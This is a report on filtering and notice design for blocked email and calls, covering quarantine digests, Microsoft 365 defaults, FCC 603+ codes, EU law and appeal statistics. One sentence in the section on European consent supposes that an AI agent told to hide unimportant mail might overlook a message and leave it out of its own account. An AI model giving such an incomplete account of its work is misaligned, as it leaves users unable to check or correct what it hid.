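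Reading the full summary takes an average of 11 minutes per recovered message, but that time is spread unevenly if the entries are sorted by doubt. The first 480 entries yield 12 wanted messages. The other 4,320 take 144 minutes and yield three, or 48 minutes each. At $20 an hour, as before, the first 12 messages cost about 44 cents each and the last three cost $16 each, which is more than the $10 estimated earlier for wrongly blocking a bank's fraud alert.

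The same reasoning gives a rule for individual messages. A summary should include a blocked message if:

chance it was wanted × harm avoided by finding it > cost of reading the entry

Reading an entry in the summary takes two seconds, which costs about 1.1 cents. If finding a message would avoid $10 of harm, the summary should include it when the chance that it was wanted is above about 0.11%. If finding it would avoid $1.50 of harm, the chance has to be above 0.74%. In the example, 2.5% of the doubtful entries are wanted, compared with 0.07% of the rest, so the summary should include only the doubtful ones in either case.

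Rare disasters complicate this. In the earlier illustration, one wrong block in 1,000 cost $50,000, so the average cost of a wrong block was about $51, enough in theory to justify reading everything. But few people would read thousands of spam entries attentively enough to spot the one that mattered.

The 80% figure is an assumption, and the case for the short summary depends on it. If the doubtful tenth held only half the mistakes, each recovered message would take about two minutes. If the filter's scores were unrelated to which blocks were mistakes, reading the tenth would be no more efficient than reading everything. An operator can estimate the real figure by checking a random sample of its blocked messages (a later section explains how). Even a good short summary leaves out messages that the filter wrongly blocked with high confidence, so users also need a searchable list of everything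 it blocked.

### How often to send a summary

Daily summaries take about the same total time to read as weekly ones, apart from the effort of opening more of them. The delay before a summary arrives matters much more. The next table shows the chance that a summary arrives soon enough, assuming that messages are blocked at random times and the recipient reads each summary immediately.

| The recipient must see the message within | Weekly summary | Daily summary | Summary every four hours |
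|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2% | 17% | 100% |
| 12 hours | 7% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 days | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the running example, a daily summary of doubtful cases would contain 1.3 entries on average, and about a quarter of days would have none to send. Alerts also become more reasonable if limited to doubtful cases. The 480 alerts would take 80 minutes a year, or just under seven minutes per recovered message. An operator could reduce this further by sending immediate alerts only for doubtful messages that look urgent, such as a call from a number that has just rung three times.

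### What Microsoft 365 tells people by default

Microsoft's mail service for organizations uses several of these designs at once. Microsoft publishes its default settings and two stricter sets it recommends, called Standard and Strict.

| Why the service stopped the email | Default | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine, with notice |
| Spam | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine, with notice |
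| High-confidence spam | Junk folder | Quarantine, with notice | Quarantine, with notice |
| Phishing | Junk folder | Quarantine, with notice | Quarantine, with notice |
| High-confidence phishing | Quarantine, no notice, administrators only | Same | Same |
| Malware | Quarantine, no notice, administrators only | Same | Same |
| How long quarantine keeps spam and phishing | 15 days | 30 days | 30 days |

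There are exceptions. For example, if an administrator creates a new spam policy in Microsoft's web portal, ordinary phishing emails go to quarantine instead of the junk folder, and the recipient normally isn't notified.

If quarantine notices are turned on, the administrator chooses whether they arrive every four hours, daily or weekly. According to Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations*, recipients with full access can release a message from the notice, while those with limited access must ask an administrator to release it.

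According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*, notices leave out messages stopped by an employer's own mail rules or by its rules against leaking data. If an administrator writes a custom policy and keeps the standard option of leaving out blocked senders, notices also leave out bulk mail. This is easy to overlook because the option's name mentions only senders.

Under the default time limit, a message quarantined on the first day of a three-week vacation expires before the employee returns. A 30-day limit leaves the employee more than a week after returning to find it.

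The stricter settings keep more mail out of the inbox and junk folder but give recipients more information about it. This makes sense because recipients can't come across a quarantined message by chance. However, under all three settings, recipients get no notice of the mail that the service classifies with the highest confidence.

### Microsoft's case for hiding the most dangerous mail

Microsoft's reason, according to *Secure by default*, is that its data indicate a user is 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in a junk folder than in quarantine. According to a customer notice reposted by Petri, this figure refers to links in high-confidence phishing emails.

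This is a good argument for taking such emails out of the junk folder, but a weaker one for keeping recipients from knowing about them. According to the same notice, users cannot take actions on email in quarantine, so a large gap in clicks is unsurprising. It doesn't show what would happen if people could see the sender and subject but not use the links. Microsoft already has the technology for this, because its quarantine preview disables every link in a message. The ratio also doesn't show how often people clicked in either place. A fall from 3% to 0.1% would prevent far more harm than a fall from 0.03% to 0.001%, though both are thirtyfold.

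Microsoft also says that its false-positive rate for high-confidence phishing is "low", without giving a number. An incident in February 2026, covered in a later section, shows that such a rate can change suddenly. The service also overrides recipients' choices. Even if an employee has put the clinic on Outlook's list of safe senders, the service quarantines any email from the clinic that it classes as high-confidence phishing. Microsoft found that these lists were too broad and did more harm than good, but an employee who has added the clinic can reasonably expect its email to arrive.

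As a middle course, administrators can turn on notices for these messages, so that recipients can see that a message exists and read its technical headers but cannot release it. They can also let recipients preview the message and request its release, which alerts an administrator by default. The employee knows that the clinic's email was expected, and the administrator checks whether it is safe. Allowing requests seems better than the default for most organizations, provided that someone answers them promptly.

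### Why some administrators don't want notices

In early 2023, Microsoft turned on notices about quarantined messages for organizations using the Standard and Strict settings. Many administrators missed the announcement. In a thread on Microsoft's forum, *Preset policies have suddenly started notifying users of quarantined messages*, OzOscroft asked what had changed, and others joined in with objections.

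One objection was that phishers send huge numbers of fake quarantine notices, and employees who get used to clicking a button in real notices may click the same button in a fake one. One administrator reported that users were already writing to ask whether the real notices were spam. Another feared that users would release dangerous messages and act on them, making the quarantine pointless. A Microsoft employee replied that the change applied only to ordinary phishing. He said this category mostly contains emails that failed checks on the sender's identity, so it can include some false positives.

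A fairly simple remedy for fake notices is to put the information somewhere a phisher can't write. For example, a mail program can show a count of doubtful messages beside the inbox. An operator that has to send an email can leave out the buttons and tell people to open the quarantine page from their usual menu. Adding a company logo, which Microsoft allows, helps much less because a phisher can copy it.

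Leaving out the buttons would also prevent security software from releasing messages that nobody asked for. Microsoft warns that other companies' security software can select buttons in Microsoft's notices at random.

The risk that users will release real scams depends on how much the operator shows them. Suppose the user in the running example wrongly releases 1% of the unwanted messages in each summary. That user would return about 48 a year to the inbox from a full summary, but fewer than five from a summary of doubtful cases. The filter already misses 97 a year, but a released message is probably more dangerous than an average missed one, because the user has looked at it and decided it is genuine. It is therefore reasonable to require an administrator's approval to release suspected phishing, but not suspected newsletters.

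One participant added that a malicious email can be harder to recognize in quarantine than in an inbox. To help the recipient judge the message, an entry should therefore include the sender's full address, the subject, the time, the reason for the block and the date it expires. It should not include working links or phone numbers from the message. The subject line can also contain a scam, such as an urgent request to call a number, so the operator may need to remove numbers from that too.

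### Do people look in the junk folder?

Much of the mail in the Microsoft table goes to a junk folder without notice, so recipients find it only if they look there. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) describes a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to the security publication's website. About 52% said they regularly checked their spam folder for wanted mail, 26% said they did so occasionally and 12% said they never did.

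These figures are old, and the respondents chose to take part. Visitors to a security website probably care more about filtering than most people, and the poll recorded what they said rather than what they did. Even so, 38% said they checked only occasionally or never, and most of them would probably miss an email that needed an answer within two days. If Graham was right that people stop checking as filters improve, the share is probably higher today.

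A mail provider can replace the 40% assumed earlier for the clinic's email with a better figure from its own records. It can count how many accounts opened the junk folder within a day, a week and a month of a block.

Another way to help is to put less in the junk folder. Microsoft (2026) describes a Promotions folder for Outlook, at the top level of the mailbox, which keeps newsletters and other legitimate bulk mail out of the inbox and the junk folder. It will be on by default when it becomes generally available. People who like newsletters will have a reason to open this folder, and the junk folder will contain fewer messages that anyone wants. Someone who never opens either folder would still not see a clinic's reminder that was wrongly sorted as a promotion.

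### Screened calls that leave no missed-call notice

Notices can also fail because of how the software works. A developer tested iPhone call screening on a pre-release version of iOS 26.1 and posted the results on Apple's developer forum. The phone was set to ask unknown callers why they were calling, and it shared its calls with an iPad, a Mac and an Apple Watch.

| What the caller did | What happened during the call | What the iPhone showed afterwards |
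|---|---|---|
| Hung up without answering, with Do Not Disturb on | The question appeared on the iPhone without lighting up the screen | No notification or badge; the call was only in the list |
| Hung up without answering, with Do Not Disturb off | The same | The same |
| Answered the questions | All the devices rang | A missed-call notification with a transcript |

In the first two tests, only the Mac displayed a missed-call notification. The developer had seen the same problems in iOS 26.0.

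The missing notices affect the callers screening is most likely to put off. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that when one of its writers used the same setting on a test version of iOS 26, most callers hung up instead of explaining themselves. If the clinic's receptionist did that, the patient would have to open the Phone app to learn that anyone had called. In *call screening*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Candler (2025) complained of missing calls because the alert is noticeable only to someone beside the phone and paying attention. Another user there had had no trouble so far.

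There are only a handful of reports, and most phones may behave differently. It is also unclear whether Apple has fixed the problem. A later copy of the developer's thread shows no reply from the company, and Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* describes version 26.6 as containing unspecified bug fixes, security updates and preparation for iOS 27. Owners can check whether their phone is affected in a minute by calling it from an unsaved number and hanging up when the questions begin.

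This should be easy to fix. When a caller hangs up during the phone's screening questions, the phone has already registered the call, so it can show an ordinary missed-call notice marked "hung up during screening". If there are many such calls, it can combine them into a daily summary.

### The right to a list of blocked calls

US phone customers can ask their phone company which calls it has blocked. In April 2021, the Federal Register published FCC rules to help callers and consumers identify blocked calls. The current text, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), applies to companies that block suspicious calls under a program that customers can join or leave. On request, the company must provide a free list of the calls it blocked in the previous 28 days within three business days, including the date, time and calling number of each. The FCC says such protections give consumers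 information "to determine whether they are missing wanted calls".

The right helps customers check a filter, but it is a poor way to recover a particular call. Customers have to suspect a problem before they ask, and a patient who asks on Tuesday could receive the list on Friday, after Thursday's appointment. The list gives phone numbers, not names, so the patient has to work out which one belongs to the clinic. If the running example were all phone calls, a 28-day list would have about 370 entries, only one of them a wanted call.

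The rule has two other gaps. It applies to the phone company that delivers the call, so the list wouldn't include calls that the handset silenced. It also doesn't cover a separate kind of blocking that customers can't refuse, which companies may use against call patterns that are highly likely to be illegal. A company that does this needs human oversight and must stop blocking the calls when it learns that they are probably lawful, but it has to tell customers only that such blocking takes place. People can therefore find out least about the blocks that the operator is most confident in, as with Microsoft's high-confidence phishing.

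That may be acceptable if those blocks are nearly always right. But the company already has to record blocked calls for its other lists, so it could offer a combined list in its app, updated daily, at little extra cost. Showing each caller's verified name, where the company has one, would make the list much faster to read.

### Consent to filtering in European law

Under European law, an operator may need the recipient's agreement before it filters at all. The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive generally forbids intercepting communications without the users' consent. In 2006, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, published an opinion on how this rule applies to email screening.

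The group accepted that mail providers could scan for viruses and spam to keep their services secure and working. Scanning for other content, such as material a provider considers objectionable, would require consent. The group also worried that spam filtering could lose legitimate mail, and recommended letting subscribers opt out, check stopped messages, and decide what kinds of spam to stop. The opinion was advisory, and the European Data Protection Board has since replaced the group.

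German criminal law goes further. Section 206 of the Criminal Code makes it an offense for someone at a telecommunications company to suppress, without authorization, a message entrusted to the company for delivery. In 2005, the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe held that this could apply to filtering email, in a case about a university that had blocked a former employee's emails. The court accepted that blocking could sometimes be justified, such as when an email carries a virus. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the section covers ordinary employers who let staff use work email privately.

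An operator in Germany takes a greater legal risk by deleting suspected spam than by moving it to a folder the recipient can open, because the recipient still receives a message that has been moved. Getting the recipient's agreement reduces the risk further.

People who consent to filtering should still be told what it stopped. Someone who agrees to spam filtering when opening an account probably doesn't know how many wanted messages it will stop. A later summary lets them see what they agreed to and change their mind. Similarly, a user who asks an AI agent to "hide anything unimportant" has consented in a sense, but can't judge the result without a record of what the agent hid. Ordinary software should keep that record, because a model that overlooked an email may also leave it out of its own account.

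### People at high risk of fraud

For some people, a notice can do more harm than good. Someone who has dementia or has been scammed before may see a list of blocked calls and return them.

Suppose such a person receives the summary of doubtful cases, with 468 unwanted entries and 12 wanted ones a year. If one unwanted entry in 1,000 leads to a loss of $18,000, roughly the mean reported loss to phone scams in 2024, the expected loss is about $8,400 a year. If each wanted message is worth $15, like the clinic's, the summary saves only $180. For someone who would fall for one unwanted entry in a million, the expected loss is about $8, so the summary is worthwhile. The expected loss equals the saving at about one in 47,000. Nobody could measure an individual's risk so precisely, but the difference between these two cases is large enough to justify treating a person who has recently lost money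 to a caller differently from everyone else.

One alternative is to block every unknown caller and give no notice. In Britain, National Trading Standards, which coordinates consumer protection work, has supplied call blockers to people at risk from scams. A device that lets only approved numbers ring will stop nearly all scam calls almost by definition, so the share of nuisance calls it blocks is a poor measure of whether it is set well. An evaluator should also count the wanted calls it stops. The recipient may not remember or know about these calls, so the evaluator would have to ask the doctor's office, pharmacy, neighbors and family whether they had been unable to get through. British hospitals are a particular problem because they often withhold their number.

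The system could instead send the notice to a trusted relative. A daughter who knows which clinic her father attends could read the doubtful entries in about 16 minutes a year and return calls for him. She would miss some calls that he would have recognized, such as one from an old friend. If she recognized two thirds of the 12 wanted calls, she would still recover eight, with almost no risk that he would call a scammer back.

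Letting a relative see who calls the father reduces his privacy and independence. A list of callers can reveal an illness, a debt, a new relationship or a conversation with a lawyer. The relative may also be the person taking his money. Giving one relative both the list and the power to block callers would make that abuse easier to hide, since that relative could block a bank investigator or another family member.

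A diagnosis alone doesn't mean that someone else should decide for the recipient. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless shown otherwise, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that they can't. Many people in the early stages of dementia can choose who should receive notices later, and an operator should ask them while they are still able to choose. Someone who has lost money to a scam but can still make decisions is entitled to refuse the arrangement, even if the family disagrees.

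The operator can also split the notices between the person and a relative. The person could get an ordinary missed-call notice when a blocked caller has been verified, for example as their own doctor's office, because returning that call carries little risk. The relative would get the doubtful entries from unverified callers, with the number and time but no recording or transcript. Calls from emergency services, lawyers and agencies that investigate abuse should always ring, regardless of the relative's settings, and should not appear on the relative's list. A second person, such as another relative or a social worker, should be able to see any change to the settings. For a person living alone with no one suitable to help, a blocker that asks unknown callers to identify themselves is probably safer than listing every blocked call or giving no notice at all, as long as someone occasionally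 checks which callers gave up.

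## What to tell the sender, and how mistakes get corrected

The sender of a wrongly blocked message is often the only person who could notice the mistake. When a phone company blocks a clinic's call to a patient, the receptionist knows about the call, but the patient has no reason to look for it. Without a notice from the phone company, however, the receptionist can't tell the blocked call from an unanswered one, and calls go unanswered many times a day.

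A sender who is told that a message was blocked can try another route. In an earlier section, the average cost of wrongly blocking one of the clinic's messages was $15, assuming that nothing else reaches the patient 25% of the time. If a notice prompts the receptionist to send a text or a letter, and this reduces the 25% to 5%, the average cost falls to $3. The sender can also dispute the block. Even a fast correction takes a day or two, which is usually too late for the blocked message, but it can keep the clinic's later calls from being blocked.

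### The case against telling senders

An operator can't notify only the senders it blocked by mistake, because it doesn't know who they are. In the running example, the filter blocks 393,200 messages a day, and only one in 328 of them is wanted. If the operator notified every blocked sender, nearly all the notices would go to spammers, who could use them to learn which numbers or wordings the filter blocks.

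Companies that block calls made similar arguments to the FCC. According to TransNexus' *Reply comments on immediate blocking notification rules*, the phone industry association USTelecom said that callers who retried blocked calls were most likely illegal robocallers. TNS said it saw almost no erroneous blocking and had found no current data showing a problem. The lack of data is weak evidence, since callers who don't know their calls were blocked can't report it.

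In a December 2020 order, the FCC rejected the objection that notifying callers of blocked calls helps bad actors. It reasoned that bad actors can already change their calling patterns quickly and are likely to switch numbers as soon as fewer of their calls connect, with or without a notice. It concluded that the benefit to legitimate callers more than offset the harm, but gave no figures.

The benefit of notifying senders may only slightly exceed the cost. Suppose every message in the running example is a call from an unknown number, at the earlier estimates of $1.50 for a wrong block and 57 cents for a missed unwanted call. If notices cut the cost of each wrong block by 80%, they save about $1,440 a day. Letting through roughly 2,500 more unwanted calls a day, only one in 155 of those the filter blocks, would cancel that saving. Correcting the filter would add to the benefit, but operators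 still have good reason to reveal as little as possible about how they filter.

How much a block notice reveals to a spammer depends on the filter. A spammer can open an account with a large mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox, so a notice reveals little more. It reveals more if the filter has learned from one person's own mail, because the spammer can't look in that person's inbox. In both cases, the operator can tell the sender that the message was blocked and how to dispute this, without giving the score or the words that raised it.

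### Refusing an email or sending a notice later

A receiving mail server can refuse an email while the sending server is still connected. It returns an error over that connection, and the sending server reports the failure to the sender. If the receiving server accepts the email and blocks it afterwards, the connection has already closed, so the sender can be notified only by a new email to the return address.

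Spammers routinely forge return addresses, so a notice sent later may go to a stranger. If half of the 392,000 unwanted messages in the running example were emails with other people's real return addresses, the service would send those people 196,000 notices a day about mail they never sent. Mail administrators call this backscatter, and other filters may start treating the service as a source of spam.

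Refusal is therefore usually the better way to inform senders, but it has drawbacks. The filter has to decide within minutes, and if it detects a danger only after delivery, it can no longer refuse the email. Refusal also leaves no copy in the recipient's junk folder. An operator can partly solve this by refusing a doubtful email but keeping a copy in quarantine, though the sender will then believe that nothing arrived. If the operator blocks an email after accepting it, it can notify the sender only where technical checks have confirmed that the sender's domain is genuine.

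If the law firm's filter did delete the court order in the Emerald Coast case, refusing the email instead might have saved the appeal by prompting the court clerk to send the order another way.

Phone calls largely avoid the problem of forged addresses. A response code goes back along the connection the caller opened, so it reaches whoever placed the call, regardless of the number displayed. If a scammer displays a clinic's number, the code goes to the scammer rather than the clinic.

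### What a blocked caller in the US should receive

US phone companies have to notify callers when they block calls based on analytics. In February 2025, the FCC chose a single code, 603+, for these notices and required full compliance by March 25, 2026. The code is part of the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up calls on internet-based phone networks. When a call fails, SIP returns a numbered code, much as a web server returns "404" for a missing page.

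The procedure has five steps:

1. The recipient's phone company blocks the call because its analytics rate the call as suspicious. It must immediately return code 603+.
2. The code carries the words "Network Blocked" and a field called the Reason header. According to Bandwidth's *SIP 603+ FAQ*, the header gives the reason for the block, the company responsible and at least one way to contact it, which can be a web page, phone number or email address.
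3. Every phone company along the call's path must pass the code back toward the caller. On internet-based networks, each must pass on the whole Reason header.
4. The caller's equipment records the code, if someone has set it up to do so.
5. The caller disputes the block. The blocking company must send a status update within 24 hours and resolve the dispute within a reasonable time, at no charge if the complaint is made in good faith.

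The 24-hour limit applies only to the update. Many callers had asked for a decision within that time, but the FCC worried that smaller phone companies couldn't meet a strict deadline and would stop offering blocking.

The industry has since set its own targets in USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026). Phone companies and the firms that rate calls for them aim to decide ordinary disputes within two business days and critical ones, such as those about fraud alerts or urgent notices from medical providers, within one. Participating companies commit to meeting these times for at least 95% of qualifying requests, though a request for more information extends them. They shouldn't charge a fee, require an account or use the dispute to sell other services.

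Even the faster target is too slow for many messages. If the clinic disputes a block on Friday evening, it may not get a decision until the end of Monday, and by then a Monday morning appointment will have passed. Participating companies can also limit how long a correction lasts, because numbers change hands and callers may return to old habits.

### Why the FCC chose a new code

The FCC had three existing codes to choose from:

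| Code | What it means | Why the FCC rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 603 | The call was declined | It doesn't distinguish a network's block from other refusals, such as a person declining the call |
| 607 | The recipient doesn't want the call | It isn't meant for blocks based on analytics, and phone companies raised privacy concerns |
| 608 | An intermediary, such as an analytics company, rejected the call | It gives the blocker's identity and contact details only with an optional attachment, which could take years to introduce |

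In 2020, the FCC required codes 607 and 608. After USTelecom petitioned against this, the FCC temporarily allowed code 603 as well. According to TransNexus' *Call blocking notification*, the National Opinion Research Center, which conducts surveys, objected that code 603 left callers no better off than before notice was required.

Code 603+ adds the missing information to a code that networks already handle. But it shares its number with the ordinary 603, so a caller's software has to read the accompanying words to tell the two apart. Some trade groups preferred 608 partly for this reason. The FCC replied that callers would also have to change their software to read 608's attachment. This seems right, since a code that is easy to recognize does little good if it doesn't identify whom to contact.

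Finding the right company used to take a long time. TCN, one of the companies that had argued for 608, told the FCC that companies like it needed 10 to 20 hours to diagnose one wrong block and open a dispute. That is one company's estimate, and TCN had an interest in better notices. Even at $20 an hour, the work would cost $200 to $400. At $15 for each lost message, a caller like the clinic would recover that cost only if correcting the block saved at least 14 to 27 later messages, which is easy for a call center but not for an office trying to reach one patient.

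The new code may still not help small callers much. A receptionist with an ordinary desk phone probably can't see a Reason header. The FCC expects most high-volume callers to update their equipment. In 2020 it declined to require a recorded announcement, which anyone could understand, because of the burden on phone companies.

Older networks that don't use SIP return a different code, 21, which has other uses and carries none of the contact details. When a call crosses both kinds of network, the caller may receive code 21 as a plain 603 and have to investigate much as before.

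### Blocks that need no notice

The FCC doesn't require a phone company to notify the caller when it blocks a call because the number is on a do-not-originate list. It also doesn't require notice when a customer asks for the block or the FCC has directed it, as long as analytics played no part. These exceptions mostly make sense, because no legitimate call should come from a number on a do-not-originate list, and a person who has blocked a former partner may not want that partner to know.

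However, do-not-originate lists can include unused numbers, and the FCC acknowledges that some phone companies can't update their lists as soon as a number comes into use. A clinic with a new number could therefore have its calls blocked without a code.

The rule almost certainly doesn't apply to apps that customers choose themselves. It covers phone companies that block calls using analytics, either directly or through another company. In 2020, the FCC said that a phone company isn't responsible for blocking by a service the consumer chose, such as an app. USTelecom's voluntary targets also exclude blocking that a consumer sets up in an app or on a phone. According to CompliancePoint's *SIP 603+*, a call stopped by an app typically looks like an unanswered call or a brief connection in the caller's records.

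The rule doesn't appear to cover handset features either, even when they rely on the phone company's judgment. When an iPhone silences a call that the carrier has identified as spam, the patient misses the call, but probably neither the carrier nor Apple has to return a 603+, because the carrier has only labeled the call and Apple isn't a phone company.

The FCC left labels out of its redress rules in 2020 because the recipient can see the label and decide whether to answer, and the caller can often leave a voicemail. That reasoning is much weaker if the phone never rings. The exemption also lets phone companies avoid disputes by labeling suspicious calls and letting handsets silence them. There is no sign that any company has done this deliberately. USTelecom's voluntary practices reduce the temptation somewhat, because they apply the same targets to disputes about labels.

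### What has happened since March 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether the code reaches callers, not whether it gets mistakes corrected. Bandwidth, which carries calls for other businesses, planned to start passing the codes back unchanged during March 2026 and to stop retrying blocked calls or sending them by another route. Twilio, whose customers place calls through its software, began passing on the Reason header for one of its main services on April 23, about four weeks after the deadline, according to its *Elastic SIP Trunking* (2026). The document's example headers from T-Mobile and AT&T include links to pages where callers can dispute a block.

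Those examples suggest that the system can work as intended, at least between large companies. ECG's *SIP 603+ Compliance and Call-Blocking Mitigation for Service Providers* lists common failures, including errors in translating codes between old and new networks and intermediate phone companies removing the Reason header. ECG sells help with these problems, so it has a reason to emphasize them, but each would give the caller less information than the rule requires.

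Companies that block calls may also face many disputes. TransNexus' *SIP 603+ blocking notification* warns phone companies about invalid requests and offers software that checks whether the company actually blocked the disputed call. This is a sensible first check, since it requires nothing from the caller and saves staff from investigating other companies' blocks. USTelecom's practices also let companies refuse repeated requests if nothing has changed.

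In early September 2026, a little over five months after the deadline, the FCC noted in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) that phone companies had taken "varying approaches" to notifying callers and resolving disputes. It also asked the public for the best sources of data on erroneous blocking, so it evidently didn't yet have a good measure of whether its rule was working.

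The number of disputes won't provide that measure. When the FCC expanded its protection for blocking in 2020, it relied partly on AT&T's report of only a "small handful" of complaints about blocking on its wholesale network, fewer than 10 of which called for any correction. If callers now learn about blocks they used to miss, disputes should rise even with the same filters. A company with few disputes may have an accurate filter, or its codes may not be reaching callers.

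### Asking the caller to explain

A filter that is unsure about a call can also question the caller. The caller then knows that software has intervened and can correct a mistake immediately. The receptionist can say "I'm calling from the clinic about Thursday's appointment", which takes a few seconds instead of two business days.

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this idea with a prototype called RobocallGuard, described in *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020). Its assistant answers incoming calls and judges the caller's response instead of the number, so it can catch robocalls that display a false number. Sharbani Pandit, one of the researchers, told Digital Trends that the phone rings only after the assistant decides the call is wanted.

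RobocallGuard stopped all of about 8,000 test robocalls. By the rule of three, the share that gets through could still be as high as about 0.04%, and that limit holds only if future robocalls resemble those in the test. The assistant correctly recognized human callers 97.8% of the time, so it failed to recognize about 2.2% of them, eleven times the false-positive rate in the running example.

Whether 2.2% is acceptable depends on whom the assistant questions. If the running example were all phone calls and the assistant questioned every caller, it would lose about 13,200 wanted calls a day, compared with the 1,200 that the filter loses. If it questioned only the callers the filter would have blocked, it would lose about 26 of those 1,200 wanted calls and let the rest through.

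In a follow-up study, *Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction* (2023), Pandit, Sarker and colleagues developed an assistant that holds a short conversation to tell whether the caller is a person or a recording. The university compares it to a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to block bots, and says callers who pass are connected to the owner, who also gets a transcript of the screening. After a user study, the researchers concluded that the assistant could preserve the experience of a phone call.

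A human scammer can pass a test that tells people from recordings, and a wanted automated call, such as one about a school closing, can fail it. Since 2023, voice software built on language models has become much better at answering questions, so robocallers may now pass tests that stopped a recording. Study participants also have a reason to finish the conversation, while a busy receptionist may hang up.

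The threshold method from earlier in the report can take these failures into account. Let a be the share of wanted callers who are lost when software questions them, and b the share of unwanted callers who get through. If u is the probability that a call is unwanted, the expected cost of questioning the caller is:

(1 − u) × a × λ + u × b

Questioning the caller is better than letting the phone ring when u / (1 − u) exceeds aλ / (1 − b). Blocking the call is better than questioning the caller when u / (1 − u) exceeds (1 − a)λ / b. The table uses the earlier cost ratio of 2.6 for unknown callers. The first row uses RobocallGuard's results, and the other rows use invented numbers.

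| Wanted callers lost | Unwanted callers who get through | Question the caller when u is | Block when u is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0% | Above 0.05 | Never |
| 20% | 10% | 0.37 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.62 to 0.87 | Above 0.87 |
| 90% | 20% | Never | Above 0.72 |

Questioning callers can be useful even if half of the wanted callers give up, because blocking would have lost all of them. Questioning has the lowest error cost for some calls as long as a and b add up to less than 100%, whatever the cost ratio. This ignores the annoyance to callers who answer, which would narrow the range of such calls somewhat.

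Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for iPhones, although they have had call screening since September 2025. Hiya's *Apple’s iOS 26 Call Screening* notes that Google introduced the feature on Pixel phones in 2018, and predicts that Apple will bring it to millions more people. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. The writer mentioned in the previous section, whose callers mostly hung up, was one person using a test version, and many of those callers may have been spammers. Even if 90% of callers hang up, screening could be working very well or very badly, depending on whether they were spammers or people the user wanted to hear from.

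A phone maker could find out more by counting how often owners later phone back a caller who hung up, or save that caller as a contact. This would miss callers whom owners never identify, so it would give only a minimum number of lost calls.

Until better figures exist, a phone should let callers who give up on the screening questions leave a message. A clinic can help by telling patients in advance which number it will call from and by training staff to answer the questions.

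### What platforms tell people whose posts they remove

Social media platforms have much more experience notifying senders. Since February 2024, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required most services that host users' content to give users a statement of reasons when restricting their content for being illegal or against the service's rules. The statement must explain what the service did, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or rule it applied and how the user can challenge the decision. The Act was written for posts and listings rather than spam filters, but it addresses the same objection that notifying senders can help spammers.

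The notice requirement has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform that removes 100,000 fake advertisements posted by automated accounts doesn't have to explain each removal. But an operator that mistakes a small business for a spammer will also apply the exception to it and send no notice, so people wrongly classed as spammers have the least chance to object. A mail provider could reduce this problem by sending a brief notice to any sender with a verified identity, even if its filter has classed the message as bulk spam.

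Studies of Reddit, where volunteer moderators run most discussion groups, suggest that explanations can improve later behavior. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, analyzed 32 million posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for operators that must send notices automatically.

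The study was observational, so explanations may not have caused all of the difference. For instance, moderators who explain removals may also write clearer rules. It is also unclear how far the result applies to filters that senders try to evade. If a clinic learns that its burst of short calls looked suspicious, it can spread them out, but a robocaller can do the same. Fewer removals after an explanation are an improvement only if the sender was honest, as most people posting on Reddit probably are.

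For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users shortly after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to consider posting again. The survey recorded users' reactions, so it can't show whether the removals were correct. A persuasive explanation could discourage someone from appealing a mistake.

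Demotion, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without removing it, is closer to silent filtering. The person who posted it can still see it and may blame the lack of response on a dull topic. In *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, reported that nearly one in ten US social media users surveyed believed a platform had done this to them in the past year. Without notices, users can't tell whether they have been demoted, so some of these people were surely wrong, and other users were surely demoted without suspecting it.

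The Digital Services Act treats demotion as a restriction that requires a statement of reasons. In 2024, a Dutch court applied this rule to X and found that it had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without adequately explaining why. Email providers do something similar when they send a message to a junk folder, and the sender normally gets no explanation.

### Why the share of successful appeals isn't the error rate

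Platforms and dispute bodies often report how many appeals succeed. As an earlier section noted, about 30% of users' appeals to platforms in the EU succeeded. The Act also lets users take a case to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025.

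Neither figure is the share of all decisions that are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. That difference is probably larger when they have to go to an outside body. Some outside rulings are also poor evidence about the post itself, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content.

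The running example shows how large the difference can be. The table assumes that senders receive notices and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

| Senders of wanted messages who appeal | Senders of unwanted messages who appeal | Appeals a day | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 393,200 | 0.3% |
| 25% | 2% | 8,140 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 416 | 5.8% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 692 | 43% |

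The filter makes the same 1,200 mistakes in every row. The appeal success rate changes only because different people appeal, so an operator could lower it by encouraging hopeless appeals without making the filter more accurate.

To work back from the success rate to the error rate, an operator has to know how much more likely people are to appeal a mistake than a correct decision. Call that ratio k, and the share of appeals that succeed s:

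share of all blocks that were wrong = s / [s + k(1 − s)]

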